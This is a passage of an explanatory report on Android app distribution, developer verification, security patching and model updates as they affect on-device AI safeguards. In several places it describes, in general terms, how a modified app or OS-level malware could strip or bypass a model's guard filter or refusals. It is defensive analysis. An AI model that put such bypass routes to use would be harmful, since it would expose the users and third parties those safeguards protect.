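Google Play reviews apps before publishing them and can remove them later. Since early 2024, it has had rules for apps that generate text, images or sound with AI. Developers must prevent their apps from producing content the store forbids, and must let users report offensive answers without leaving the app. However, the rules set no minimum refusal rate, and a reviewer who tries a few requests would probably not notice that a version refuses less than the original. If the app downloads its model after installation, the developer can also change the model after the review.

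Phone makers such as Samsung, Xiaomi and Transsion review apps for their own stores, but they have no common standard for generative apps. Since September 2025, Chinese law has required app stores in China to ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and, if it does, to check how the app labels that content. These labels identify text and pictures made by AI, but don't affect what the model refuses to make.

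*Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* (Ticong, 2025) describes F-Droid, the best-known open-source store, as a non-profit project that carries only free and open-source apps and reviews them to exclude adverts and trackers. According to heise's *F-Droid*, the store ties each app to its published source code, so users can be confident that nobody has tampered with it. This does not depend on knowing the developer's real identity. Anyone who read the code could see if somebody had removed an AI app's word filter, but they could not see if somebody had changed the model's refusals, because nobody can check weights by reading them.

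| Source of the app | Checks before publication | Checks afterwards | Rules for generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Review of the app and the developer's identity | Scanning, user reports and removal | Yes, on forbidden content and user reports |
| Phone makers' stores | Review by the company; standards vary | Removal by the company | Vary; Chinese law requires stores to check labels |
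| F-Droid | Review of the source code | Removal from the catalogue | No test of a model's answers |
| Modified-app websites | Little or none, according to their operators | Copyright complaints, which don't work at scale | None known |
| Files passed on by chat | None | Scanning on certified phones only | None |

### Which sources deliver the most unwanted apps?

*Beyond Google Play* (Wang et al., 2018) compared more than 6 million apps from Google Play and 16 Chinese markets, including some run by phone makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and OPPO and others run by internet companies such as Tencent and Baidu. Malicious, fake and cloned apps were much more common in the Chinese markets than in Google Play. Large, identifiable companies therefore don't necessarily check their stores well. But these results are eight years old and come from a country without Google Play, so they are a poor guide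 to the stores that Xiaomi or Transsion now run in Africa or South-East Asia.

In *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020) measured what reached people's phones, using records from a security company's software on 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. Their "unwanted" apps include malware and less serious nuisances such as aggressive advertising.

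| Source | Share of all installations | Share of unwanted installations | Share of the source's apps that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87% | 67% | 0.6% |
| Alternative stores | 5.7% | More than 10% | 3.2% |
| Web browser | Very small | Very small | 3.8% |

Google Play had the lowest rate of unwanted apps but delivered two thirds of them, because nearly nine in ten installations came from it. The rates in the last column are useful for deciding where to get an app, but a government trying to reduce the total number of infected phones can't ignore Google Play.

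The gap between stores also depends on whether researchers count apps or installations. Apps from alternative stores were about five times as likely to be unwanted as apps from Google Play. Going by the shares in the first two columns, installations from alternative stores were only slightly more than twice as likely to be unwanted as those from Google Play. The two ratios probably differ because the last column counts each app once, however many people installed it.

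Google reports a much larger gap. In August 2025, it said its analysis had found over 50 times more malware from sources on the internet than among apps available through Google Play. It didn't explain how it had counted, and it has an interest in the result. The *ModZoo* ratio of roughly ten for altered apps comes from researchers with no such interest. The ratios cover different sources and define malware differently, so they can't establish how much riskier sideloading is, but all of them show less malware in the official store.

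None of these studies counted AI apps or tested a model. An app whose model answers every harmful request would pass as clean in all of them unless it also stole data, showed intrusive adverts or did something else that antivirus programs look for.

### What does Play Protect block?

Play Protect, the scanner that comes with certified Android phones, checks apps from any source, including files sent by chat. Moon (2026) explains in *Before you disable Google Play Protect, here's what you need to know* that it warns of malicious apps and blocks them. The phone's owner can switch it off.

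Scammers can produce new files faster than scanners can be updated to recognise them, so in February 2024 Google began testing a simpler rule in Singapore. Play Protect blocked any app that came from a web browser, messaging app or file manager and requested permissions that fraudsters often abuse. These permissions let an app read text messages or notifications, or use accessibility features to read the screen and press buttons for the user. Such an app can steal the one-time codes that banks send.

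Google later reported that it had blocked nearly 900,000 risky installations in Singapore. By the end of 2024, it had run the same pilot in other countries, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It reported a total of 36 million blocked attempts to install more than 200,000 apps on 10 million devices. That is more than three attempts per device, so many people evidently tried again after the first block. The totals show that the rule worked on a large scale in countries where many people have cheap phones, but not how many of the blocked apps were harmful, since legitimate apps can request the same permissions.

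This rule would stop few altered AI apps. An offline chatbot can write a scam message without any of those permissions, and the user can then copy the text into a messaging app. Play Protect would block a modified AI app if somebody had also added code to steal bank codes. That would protect the person who installed it, but not the people who receive scam messages written with a copy that lacks that code.

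### How developer verification works

Through Android developer verification, Google confirms who an app's developer is but doesn't review the app's content. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* compares this to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening.

The developer first opens an account. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, a full account for distributing apps outside Google Play costs $25 and requires proof of identity. An organisation also needs a business identification number, which is free but can take up to 28 days to arrive. Students and hobbyists can instead open a limited account without a fee or government ID. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google has raised the number of devices they can share apps with from 20 to 50. The developer has to authorise each device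 by hand, according to Android Authority's *We finally know how Android's new app verification rules will actually work* (2025).

The developer then registers each app's package name, which Android uses to tell apps apart, and the certificate of the key that signs the app. To prove that they control the key, the developer puts a short code tied to their account into an APK, signs it with that key, and uploads it to Google. They don't have to hand over the key itself.

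The third part is Android Developer Verifier, a program on the phone that checks whether a verified developer has registered an app when somebody installs it. 9to5Google reported that the program would start to appear in phones' settings in April 2026. In June, Forsythe (2026), Google's director of product management for Android app safety, wrote in *Android developer verification* that Google was beginning to install it automatically on most Android devices. According to Android Authority, the check sometimes requires an internet connection. This could be a problem for people who share apps by memory card because they have no mobile data.

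The check applies to certified phones with Android 7 or later. Google delivers it through Google Play services, which it can update without the phone maker, so a cheap phone that no longer gets new versions of Android can still get the check. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) cites F-Droid's estimate that more than 95% of Android devices outside China are certified.

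Sharma (2026), in *There's one group of Android users Google's new sideloading rules won't affect*, reports that the check won't run on phones with LineageOS, a replacement version of Android that some people install themselves. Google says the check also won't run on phones in comprehensively sanctioned countries, because Google can't legally do business with developers there. People in those countries can still install any app, but without whatever protection the check provides.

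### Did the September start cover files from websites?

Google began enforcing the requirement on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It covered apps installed from seven stores: Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store, Honor's App Market, OPPO's App Market, Transsion's Palm Store, vivo's V-Appstore and Xiaomi's GetApps.

The September deadline didn't cover files downloaded from websites. An answer that Google updated on 15 July says that the deadline applied only to the seven stores, and that the requirement didn't yet apply to apps that people sideload or get from other stores. Google's other statements had been confusing on this point. The help page with its airport comparison says that any app installed on a certified phone in the four countries would have to be registered from September. Forsythe's June timeline also said that people could sideload unregistered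 apps by the slower route or from a computer, which suggests that the ordinary way would no longer work.

Nothing had changed for downloaded files by early December 2026. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) quotes the schedule Google announced in November. The worldwide rollout will begin in January 2027 with the same seven distributors, and Google will then extend it "over several months" to all installation sources on certified phones. Google gave no separate date for websites or files shared by chat.

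Enforcement therefore began with stores that were already run by companies. For now, someone in Jakarta can install an altered AI app from a website much as they could before September.

According to the announcement, registered apps also account for over 99% of Android app installations worldwide. That figure doesn't measure how much of the problem is solved, because popular apps from large developers make up most installations, while modified apps would mostly fall in the rest. The 2020 study shows why a source with a tiny share of installations can still be the riskiest for its users.

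### What would happen to a modified app in 2027?

Suppose somebody removes the guard model from a health app, signs the altered copy with their own key and puts it on a website. If they keep the original package name, their key won't match the one the real developer registered. Once the check covers apps from websites, a certified phone should therefore refuse to install the copy through the normal process.

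The modifier could register the copy under a new package name, and people could then install it normally. Google would know who had registered it, unless the modifier used a false or borrowed identity. Websites that offer thousands of modified apps would have to sign and register each one. Most of the markets in *ModZoo* mainly used test or default certificates, so they would probably have to change how they work. A limited account would let the modifier avoid showing ID, but it covers only 50 devices, which is enough for a family or a school class but not for a public website.

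The other option is to leave the app unregistered and rely on users to take the slower route, which Google calls the "advanced flow". The user turns on developer options in the phone's settings, allows apps from unverified developers, and confirms that nobody is pressuring them. They then restart the phone and wait 24 hours before confirming the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. After that, they can allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

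Google designed these steps to stop scams in which a caller keeps the victim on the line and talks them through installing malware. Restarting the phone ends the call, and the wait gives the victim time to ask somebody else. Both should work against these scams, but they will do much less to stop people who want the modified app and are happy to wait a day. With altered AI apps, the steps will probably deter mainly casual users, such as someone who taps a link from a cousin and gives up when the phone blocks the installation.

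The wait also applies once per phone rather than once per app, so someone who chooses the indefinite setting to install a harmless game can later install an altered chatbot by tapping "Install Anyway" on a warning. People can still avoid the wait entirely by using Android's developer tools to install unregistered apps from a computer.

The seven-day option can stop apps from getting safety fixes. According to Google, a phone can update an unregistered app only while the advanced flow is on, or from a computer. Someone who allows such apps for a week and then forgets about the setting will keep the app but stop receiving new versions. If the app is an honest open-source assistant whose developer never registered, a known fault in its filter could remain on the phone.

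### F-Droid's objections and Google's replies

F-Droid argues that the requirement could end the project. According to heise, F-Droid says it can't take over the identity of apps on behalf of their developers or force independent contributors to register with Google. The technical problem may be solvable, because Google allows several signing keys for one package name, so developers could register a key that F-Droid uses alongside their own. But F-Droid's catalogue would then depend on whether thousands of volunteers were willing to register.

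F-Droid also objects to a single company having this power. Ticong quotes its warning that the rule would create a "choke point". Keep Android Open, a campaign against the requirement, argues that governments already press Google to remove apps and that identity checks would make this censorship easier. A developer who writes an app for activists under an authoritarian government may have good reason to withhold their ID. The campaign adds that criminals can register too, and that Play Protect already scans for malware without needing the developer's identity.

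The slower route doesn't satisfy the critics either. Keep Android Open points out that it runs through Google Play services, so Google could tighten or remove it without an update to Android. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in a poll of Android Authority's readers, 82% called the approach overkill or said it made Android less open. Readers of a site for Android enthusiasts are the people most likely to sideload, so the poll is weak evidence of what ordinary phone owners think.

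Google replied in 2025 that sideloading "is not going away" and that verified developers could still distribute their apps through any store or directly to users. It says verification is meant to create accountability. At present, someone whose harmful app Google has blocked can publish another under a new name, and requiring a registered identity makes that slower and more expensive. For people who don't want to give their ID, Google points to the limited accounts and the advanced flow. Google's *Android developer verification* also links to a guide to registering apps distributed through open-source stores.

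Both sides sometimes overstate their case. Keep Android Open says that Google will block every unregistered app "with no opt-out", but then describes the nine steps for opting out. F-Droid's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Malware* calls the verifier a virus to protest software that people can't remove, but the label isn't evidence that the verifier steals anything. Google says that it isn't limiting choice, but a day's wait and a series of warnings will make fewer people choose an unregistered app.

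Google's argument that identity checks slow down repeat offenders is plausible, but the initial rollout in four countries has not tested it well. Almost all apps on Google Play were already registered by June, and the sources that critics and scammers care about most were exempt. Reports of the November announcement give the number of registrations but no figures on whether malware or fraud changed. The expansion to all sources will be a much better test, especially if Google releases malware and fraud figures for the months before and after the expansion reaches each country.

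F-Droid, meanwhile, is preparing to keep operating. Mehta (2026), in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*, reports that the project announced a completely rewritten version of its app in September, a few days before enforcement began.

If the requirement drove F-Droid out, users would lose one of the few stores where outsiders can check whether an app's code still contains its safeguards, while a website offering modified apps would pass Google's check if it had a registered front man. That would be bad for AI safety, but it isn't the most likely result, since F-Droid users are more willing than most people to go through the slower route.

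### Store rules in Singapore, Brazil and Indonesia

National law can require more of a store than Google's check does. Since March 2025, Singapore's media regulator has applied a code of practice to five large app stores, including Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and Huawei's AppGallery. These stores must limit users' exposure to harmful content, protect children in particular, and let people report problems. Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, Honor and Transsion also run stores that take part in developer verification, but the code doesn't cover them.

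Brazil's law on children's online safety took effect in March 2026. It makes app stores and operating systems responsible for establishing users' ages, supporting parental controls and passing an age signal to apps. An AI app could use that signal to apply an age limit without asking every child for a birth date, but a modified copy of the app could ignore it.

Indonesia relies more on blocking. Under a 2020 regulation, online services must register with the government and remove prohibited content within 24 hours of an order, or four hours in urgent cases. The government can block services that don't comply, and in 2022 it briefly blocked PayPal and the games store Steam for failing to register. It could also block a website that offers altered AI apps, but the operator could move to a new address, and people who had already downloaded the apps could keep sharing them.

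All three countries can put pressure on companies that have local business to lose, so their laws can help improve official stores and phone makers' stores, which most people use. These laws can do little about anonymous websites and files shared in private chats.

### What knowing the developer's name does for AI safety

Verification would help most when a real business sells an AI app with bad safeguards. Suppose a company offers a companion chatbot for teenagers on its own website and the bot encourages self-harm. At present, a regulator may not be able to find out who made it. Once registration covers websites, Google will have the developer's verified identity, which authorities can request through Google's usual legal process. The company would also find it harder to return under another name after closing down.

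This works only after somebody has noticed the problem. Google doesn't collect information about an app's content or functions during verification, so the register can't show which apps contain a language model. Google also presents verification as a measure against malware and scams. An app that answers questions it should refuse is not malware in the usual sense, and it isn't clear that Google would withdraw a developer's registration for it.

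A verified developer can also weaken safeguards by accident. They could build an app with a compressed model that no longer refuses most of what the original refused, register the app under their real name, and publish it in all seven stores without breaking a verification rule.

The check has no effect on models that users download separately. Google's AI Edge Gallery and similar apps can come from verified developers and pass every scan, but the model files that users open in them are not APKs and have no package name or signing certificate for the phone to look up. Anyone whose phone has enough memory can therefore run a model with its refusals removed, without installing an altered app.

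## Do security patches and model updates reach cheap phones?

Security fixes often reach cheap phones late, and they stop while many of the phones still work. In October 2026, about 44% of active Android devices ran a version for which Google no longer issues system fixes. Model fixes are delivered separately, so a phone that no longer gets security patches can sometimes still get a corrected model. But most cheap phones can't run the system models that are easiest to replace, and nobody can force a correction onto a model file that a user has downloaded.

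### From Google's bulletin to the owner

When somebody reports a flaw in Android, Google's security team confirms it, rates its severity and writes a fix. Each phone maker ships its own version of Android, so Google can't send most fixes straight to phones. It gives the fixes privately to phone and chip makers and later lists them in a public bulletin. Google (2026) says in its April 2026 bulletin that it notifies these partners at least a month before publication.

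Until mid-2025, each monthly Android security bulletin listed all the fixes that were ready. Android Enterprise's *Change in cadence of Android Security Bulletins* (2025) announced that full bulletins would appear only in March, June, September and December, with urgent fixes in between. The July 2025 bulletin listed no flaws and the September one listed 119, according to Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025). Fewer, larger updates are easier for a company that maintains dozens of cheap models. But partners now learn about some flaws several months before the public does, which gives attackers more time to exploit a leak.

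Under the new schedule, a single month's update can still fix many flaws. Arghire (2026) reports in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that the worst of that month's flaws let an attacker run code on a phone without its owner doing anything.

Some fixes have to start with the company that made the phone's chips. Qualcomm, MediaTek, Samsung and Unisoc supply 99% of smartphone chipsets and write the low-level software that runs on them. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy, 2024) linked 3,676 chipset flaws to 437 chipsets and 6,866 phone models. A single flaw often affected hundreds or thousands of phone models, and chip makers carried many flaws from one chip generation to the next. They rarely met the usual 90-day deadline for dealing with a reported flaw. A phone maker that wants to keep supporting an old budget phone therefore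 depends on the chip maker to keep supporting the chip.

The phone maker adds the fixes to its own version of Android, tests the result, and sets the security patch level, a date in the phone's settings that shows which bulletin the phone is up to. Each bulletin has one date ending in 01, which covers Android itself, and another ending in 05, which also covers chips and other components. Acar, Tuncay and colleagues (2024) found in *50 Shades of Support* that Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo typically used the 01 date, so a recent date on one of their phones doesn't prove that its chip flaws are fixed.

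Samsung has to make about 20,000 variations of a single security update to cover every model, country and carrier. Carriers may also have to approve updates for the phones they sell under their own brand. The owner then has to download the update and restart the phone.

Since Android 10, Google has been able to update some components of Android directly through Google Play system updates, much as it updates an app, without going through the phone's maker. There were 25 such components when Acar and colleagues wrote their paper. These updates can't fix flaws in a chip's software or in parts of Android that the maker controls. In April 2026, they included no security fixes.

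### How long do phone makers take?

Acar and colleagues collected about 367,000 official update records from 2014 to 2023, covering 599 devices from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google. Almost 97% of the records are Samsung's, because Samsung lists updates separately for each combination of model, country and carrier. The study is therefore much more informative about Samsung than about the others.

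Many Samsung phones start with monthly updates, then move to quarterly and twice-yearly ones as they age. The delay in the table is the time from Google's release of a patch level to Samsung's release of an update that contains it. It doesn't include the time the owner takes to install the update.

| Samsung's schedule | Average number of updates | Median time between first and last update | Average delay |
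|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 33 | 1,034 days | 25 days |
| Quarterly | 9 | 560 days | 42 days |
| Twice-yearly | 4 | 442 days | 62 days |

For some models the delay reached 300 days, even though Samsung still listed them as supported.

Cheap phones often start on a slower update schedule. None of the four Android Go devices on Samsung's list had completed a period of monthly support. They got 108 days of twice-yearly support on average, compared with 372 days for devices with Samsung's Knox security system. Four devices are too few for a firm conclusion, but these are the study's closest figures for the cheapest phones.

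The average Samsung device received updates for 757 days, the average Oppo device for 583, and the average Xiaomi device for 170. The Xiaomi figure is probably too low. It comes mostly from a third-party website's archive, which had about three updates for each model and region, and the team acknowledges that it may have missed some. Xiaomi and Oppo released their updates fairly quickly, with average delays of 32 and 35 days. But delay alone is a poor measure of support. Two variants of Oppo's Reno4 got updates within ten days of Google's release, but the updates stopped after the second one.

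Google's Pixel phones received every monthly update without delay. A Google employee co-wrote the paper and Google helped fund the research, but the result isn't surprising, because Google had only 20 devices in the study and doesn't have to adapt another company's software.

Update frequency and delays vary between countries, but not simply with income. During monthly support, Samsung devices in Luxembourg, Russia, Switzerland, Uzbekistan and India received about 38 updates, with delays of 18 to 21 days. Those in Honduras, Costa Rica, Paraguay, Ecuador and Jamaica received 15 to 17 updates over almost the same period, with delays of 46 to 52 days. On the quarterly schedule, devices in Mauritius and Zambia received one update, 67 days late. Yet devices in Sweden and Norway received only five, while those in Vietnam received 12.

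Oppo devices in Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa received about three to five updates in their lifetime, compared with ten or more in Italy, France, Japan and India. The makers don't explain these differences, so their causes can't be determined from the study. Carriers seem to make little difference. During monthly support, the average wait for an update was 29 days for Samsung phones sold by carriers and 26 days for other Samsung phones.

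Phones on a support list don't always get updates either. One variant of the Galaxy A7 (2018) got its last update 1,272 days before Samsung removed the phone from its list. Such cases were a minority, at least among phones with a guaranteed support date. Of 5,125 Samsung variants with that guarantee under a Google programme for business phones, 94% had received an update in the previous two months, and about 4% had received none for a year.

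The study doesn't cover Transsion's brands (Tecno, Itel and Infinix). It also excludes Vivo, Motorola and Nokia because they didn't publish complete enough update histories. A company that earns a few dollars on each phone has little money for years of maintenance, so the smallest budget brands may well do worse than the four in the study. Nobody can tell how much worse until these companies publish their records or someone collects the updates as they come out.

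### What builds up after the last update

Acar and colleagues also estimated how many known flaws build up once updates stop. For each phone, they counted the flaws published after its last update that affect its chipset or its last Android version. An unpatched phone had 76 such flaws on average after three months, 382 after two years and about 600 after five. Up to 50 of those in the first two years were critical. On average, an attacker could exploit 89% of the flaws without the owner doing anything, and 27% over a network.

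These are counts of matching database entries, and the team didn't try to break into the phones. A phone may not use the faulty component, or Google may have repaired it through a Google Play system update. The averages also cover only phones with at least one matching flaw. The number of critical flaws levels off after about two years, but the phones may still be getting riskier. Google's bulletins list only the versions it still fixes, so a new flaw that also affects an old version may never be recorded against that version.

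Missing security patches put at risk the protections that rely on Android to keep apps apart and system files unaltered. An attacker who gains full control of the phone can bypass these protections. Missing patches don't directly affect a model's refusals, because they don't change its weights.

### How many phones no longer get fixes?

Google rarely publishes the shares of Android versions, and when it does, it gives cumulative figures in Android Studio, its software for app developers. Journalists subtract to get each version's share, as heise online's *New numbers on version distribution* explains. The table combines the December 2025 shares from NoypiGeeks with the October 2026 shares from IT之家's *超越所有前代！Android 16用这个数据证明了它是最成功的安卓系统* (2026).

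| Android version | December 2025 | October 2026 | Did Google's October 2026 fixes cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or older | 42.1% | 31.8% | No |
| 13 | 13.9% | 11.8% | No |
| 14 | 17.2% | 15.3% | Yes |
| 15 | 19.3% | 14.7% | Yes |
| 16 | 7.5% | 25.4% | Yes |
| 17 | Not yet released | 1.0% | Yes |

The share of Android devices too old for system fixes rose slightly in ten months, from 42.1% to 43.6%, even though the share on Android 12 or older fell by more than 10 percentage points. It rose because fixes for Android 13 also ended, in early March 2026 (Arntz, 2026, *Google issues Android security updates*).

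The share of Android users on versions that no longer get patches was also about this high seven years ago. Laughlin reports in *More than one billion Android devices at risk of malware threats* that 42.1% of active Android users were on version 6 or older in May 2019, and that Google issued no system patches for those versions that year. People move to newer versions, but Google stops patching old ones at about the same rate.

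The figures count devices that contacted the Google Play store during one week, according to Sharma's *Android 17 is barely making a dent* (2026). They leave out most phones in China, which don't have Google Play, and phones that were offline all week. Old versions are probably more common where people buy cheap or second-hand phones and keep them longer, but Google doesn't publish a breakdown by country, so we can't tell by how much. Google offers app developers more detailed data through the Play Console, including breakdowns by Android version and memory. A developer planning an on-device model could use these to see how many of the phones that can run it are too old for security fixes.

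A phone's Android version is only a rough guide to whether it gets fixes. A phone with Android 15 is unprotected if its maker has stopped preparing updates for it, and a maker can adapt a fix for Android 13 itself. Google's fixes could cover the 56.4% of devices on Android 14 or newer, but some of them will get the fixes months late or not at all. Arntz notes that Samsung updates several models in its cheaper Galaxy A line only once a quarter.

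An old version means that known flaws probably remain open, but it doesn't prove that anyone has attacked the phone. An attacker still needs a method that works on that model, a way to reach the phone, and a reason to attack it. *Google Warns Over 1 Billion Android Phones Are Now at Risk* (Jungco, 2026) describes phones exposed to attack and doesn't count infected ones. Google says its Play Protect scanner still works on phones running Android 7 or later.

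Laughlin's article describes a test in which a laboratory infected all five old phones it tried. One attack, which worked on all five, used a Bluetooth flaw that Google had fixed only in newer phones. Another relied on tricking the owner into installing an app and granting it permissions, which can also happen on a fully updated phone. Laughlin says unsupported phones carry a higher risk but won't immediately have problems.

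### Are support periods getting longer?

The records in *50 Shades of Support* end in 2023, and some makers have since promised much longer support, even for budget phones. In 2024, Samsung promised six years of security updates for the Galaxy A16. It is too early to know whether Samsung will keep that promise, and the promise doesn't help people who bought their phones before then.

Some of the pressure comes from governments. Since June 2025, the European Union's ecodesign rules have covered operating-system updates for new phone models. Makers must keep the updates they provide available for free for at least five years after they stop selling a model. The rule refers to updates that the maker provides, so how many it must produce is open to argument. British law has required makers since April 2024 to state how long a product will get security updates, but it doesn't set a minimum. In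 the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has recommended clearer support information, according to Acar and colleagues.

European rules could help buyers elsewhere if a maker sells the same phone everywhere and finds it cheaper to maintain one version of the software. But makers can treat variants of a phone differently. One variant of the Galaxy S20 FE 5G in Hungary got its last recorded update in October 2020, while another in Bulgaria was still getting updates in March 2023. A law on stated support periods would be easier to enforce if it applied to each variant and not just to the model name.

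### How a corrected model reaches the phone

Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives dangerous advice about medicines when asked in Swahili, so it trains, compresses, tests and releases a better version. How the old version reached people's phones determines who can replace it with the new one.

| Where the model is | Who can replace it | What happens in a modified app | What happens on an offline phone |
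|---|---|---|---|
| In the operating system | Google or Apple | The app can probably use the corrected model | The old model stays until the phone reconnects |
| Packed inside an app | The app's developer, with a new version of the app | Android rejects the developer's update | The old model stays unless somebody brings the new app as a file |
| Downloaded by an app | The app's developer, from a server | The app may still fetch the correction, unless the modifier has prevented it | The old model stays until the phone reconnects |
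| Downloaded by the user | Only the user | The file doesn't depend on the original app | The old model stays unless the user copies a new file |

A system model is the easiest to correct because Google can replace Gemini Nano through AICore without a new version of every app that uses it. Google also doesn't have to wait for the phone maker to prepare a full system update, so a supported phone could get a better model even if its security patches were late. However, supported phones are mostly flagships, and Google could decide that an older chip can't run the next version of the model.

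Apple has more control because it makes both the phone and its operating system and sends updates directly to users. It introduced its on-device language model in 2024 for the iPhone 15 Pro and newer iPhones. An older, cheaper second-hand iPhone may therefore get security fixes but be unable to run the model.

Central updates can also cause problems for apps. If Google replaces Gemini Nano, the instructions and filters that a developer tested with the old version may not work as well with the new one. During a gradual update, users of the same app may have different versions of the model. A correction that makes the model refuse dangerous questions more often could also make a health app refuse legitimate ones.

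When a model is built into an app, the app's developer is responsible for correcting it. An app from Google Play can update automatically, and its developer can keep supporting old Android versions even after the phone maker stops issuing patches. A cheap phone is therefore more likely to get a new model than a new version of Android. But an app installed from a file may not update automatically, and some users turn off updates to save data.

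Updating the app doesn't always update the model. If the app downloads its model separately, the developer has to point the new version of the app to the new file, or the old one may stay in use. The safest way to replace the model is to download the new file alongside the old one, check that it is complete and genuine, confirm that the model loads, and only then delete the old file. For a 1.7 GB model, this temporarily takes 3.4 GB of storage. An app could save space by deleting the old model first, but a failed download would then leave the user with no assistant.

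A developer who considers the old model too dangerous to keep can make the app check a server for a list of withdrawn versions, but this works only when the phone is online. The developer could also cover offline phones by making the model stop working after, say, 60 days without contact, but that could take a maternal health assistant away from a clinic with no signal. Somebody who modifies the app can also remove the check. For most faults, it would be better to keep the assistant working and only stop it from answering questions on the affected subject.

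When a user has downloaded a model file, its publisher can release a better version and ask people to switch. The app that runs the file might warn the user if its developer has added a way to recognise the old version. Otherwise the user has to hear about the fault, find a corrected build that fits the phone, and replace the file by hand.

### What does it cost to download a new model?

A corrected model with 3 billion parameters is a download of about 1.7 GB. If the developer has retrained it, weights may have changed throughout the file, so sending only the differences might not save much. The cost of the download as a share of monthly income is:

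share of income = 1.7 × price per gigabyte ÷ monthly income

The GSMA reports the share of a month's income that an entry-level handset costs. If the handset costs about $54, those shares put the income of the poorest fifth of people at roughly $123 a month across low- and middle-income countries and $71 in Sub-Saharan Africa.

Data prices vary widely between countries and even between bundles. In one hypothetical country, people earn $123 a month and a gigabyte costs $0.50, so downloading the new model would cost $0.85, or 0.7% of a month's income. In another, people earn $71 a month and a gigabyte costs $3, so the same download would cost $5.10, or 7.2% of a month's income. Four such updates a year would cost people in the second country 29% of a month's income, which is more than many would pay to fix a fault they may never have noticed.

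Free Wi-Fi would remove this cost for people who can get to it. Someone could also bring the file on a memory card, provided the app can check that it comes from the developer. Making the corrections smaller would help most. If the fault is in the app's instructions or word filter, the developer can replace a few kilobytes of text without changing the model.

A fault in the model itself might be fixable with an adapter, a small set of numbers that adjusts the existing weights. One table of weights in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 25 million weights. A typical adapter for it consists of two narrow tables, 3,072 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, which together contain only about 180,000 numbers. The engine multiplies the two tables together and adds the result to the original weights.

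Adapters of this kind for all the main tables in all 28 layers contain about 24 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 49 MB, or 3% of the size of the full model. In the more expensive of the two imaginary countries, downloading them would cost about $0.15, compared with $5.10 for the full model.

An adapter can't fix everything, and it works only if the app's inference engine supports it. The developer would also have to test it with the exact compressed build that users have installed, because an adapter trained with the original weights may work less well with that build's rounded weights. But a small correction that most users install could prevent more harm than a better model that few can afford to download.

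### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that has published a model's weights can take down its own copy and ask other sites to do the same, which makes the model harder to find. But it can't delete the copies on people's phones, and it usually doesn't know who has them. Those copies can run without contacting the company.

A licence doesn't change this, because it only sets out what people may legally do with the file. Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable for people who keep to its terms, so Google couldn't withdraw their permission even if it found a serious fault. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence is stricter. If Meta ends the agreement because someone broke it, that person must stop using the model and delete it. Meta could enforce this against a company that sells an app under its own name, but would struggle to do so against an anonymous user with a file on a memory card.

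The old file is also hard to recognise and block. An app or hosting site can check a file's hash against a list of withdrawn models, but every new compressed build has a different hash. The altered models that 10a Labs counted averaged more than two such builds each.

A company can still help by withdrawing a model, because new users will mostly find the corrected version, honest developers can switch to it, and the best-known apps can stop recommending the old one. This works best for faults that users want fixed, such as bad medical advice. If the fault is that the model answers requests it should refuse, the people most likely to misuse it have a reason to keep the old file.

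## What can a safeguard do on a phone that is already infected?

If malware is part of a phone's operating system, it can get around almost any safeguard that runs on the phone. An AI app relies on Android to pass on what the user types, load the model and display the answer, and the malware can interfere with each of these steps. Security companies have found such malware on hundreds of thousands of Android devices, many of them cheap. Its operators have mostly used it to make money from advertising, and no public report describes it altering an AI model's safeguards.

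### How an app depends on Android

Suppose a health assistant runs entirely on the phone, with a guard model that checks each answer. The user types a question, and Android passes it to the app. The app runs both models in memory that Android assigns. If the guard model approves the answer, Android displays it on the screen. The app can't easily tell whether Android did any of this correctly, because it gets nearly all its information about the phone from Android.

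Android normally keeps each app in a sandbox, with its own memory and files, so a malicious game can't read the health assistant's conversations unless the owner gives it powerful permissions or it exploits a flaw. Malware in the operating system can read them without either, because it is part of the software that enforces the sandbox.

Malware could disable the app's filter by changing the copy of the app running in memory, without altering the APK. The file on the phone would keep its original hash and the developer's signature, and the user would still see the genuine app. If the app checked its own model file for changes, the malware could alter the result of that check too.

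### How Keenadu got into every app

The best-documented recent case is Keenadu, a backdoor (malware that gives somebody else control of a device). Securelist's *Divide and conquer*, a February 2026 report from the Russian security company Kaspersky, explains how it works. Android starts every app as a copy of a process called Zygote. Somebody had added Keenadu's code to a library Zygote uses, so each app started with the malware already inside it. Another part of Keenadu ran in the process that controls the whole system, where it could grant any permission to any app. Keenadu's operators could then send the phone extra modules written for particular apps.

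The researchers examined firmware, the system software that comes with a device, for tablets made by Alldocube. Every infected version had a valid digital signature. An attacker who broke into the company's update server wouldn't normally have obtained the secret key needed to sign the firmware, so the researchers think somebody added the malicious code earlier, while the company or a supplier was preparing the firmware. The code was disguised as a component from the chip maker MediaTek, which makes no such component, so Alldocube may not have known about it.

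Official updates also spread the malware. The first firmware for one Alldocube model, from November 2023, was clean, but every later version up to May 2024 contained Keenadu. Installing updates promptly would have infected the tablet, and ignoring them would have left it exposed to other known flaws. The model's protected hardware area for playing films didn't prevent the infection.

The modules that Kaspersky obtained clicked on adverts, claimed payments for app installations and redirected searches in Chrome. They also sent the user's search queries to the attackers, even in incognito mode, according to Kaspersky (2026). Kaspersky couldn't get the modules meant for the Amazon, Shein and Temu shopping apps, so the known modules don't show everything that Keenadu has done. On some devices, Kaspersky found a version of the malware inside the face-unlock service. That service contains machine-learning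 models, but Kaspersky doesn't report any change to them.

### How common is preinstalled malware?

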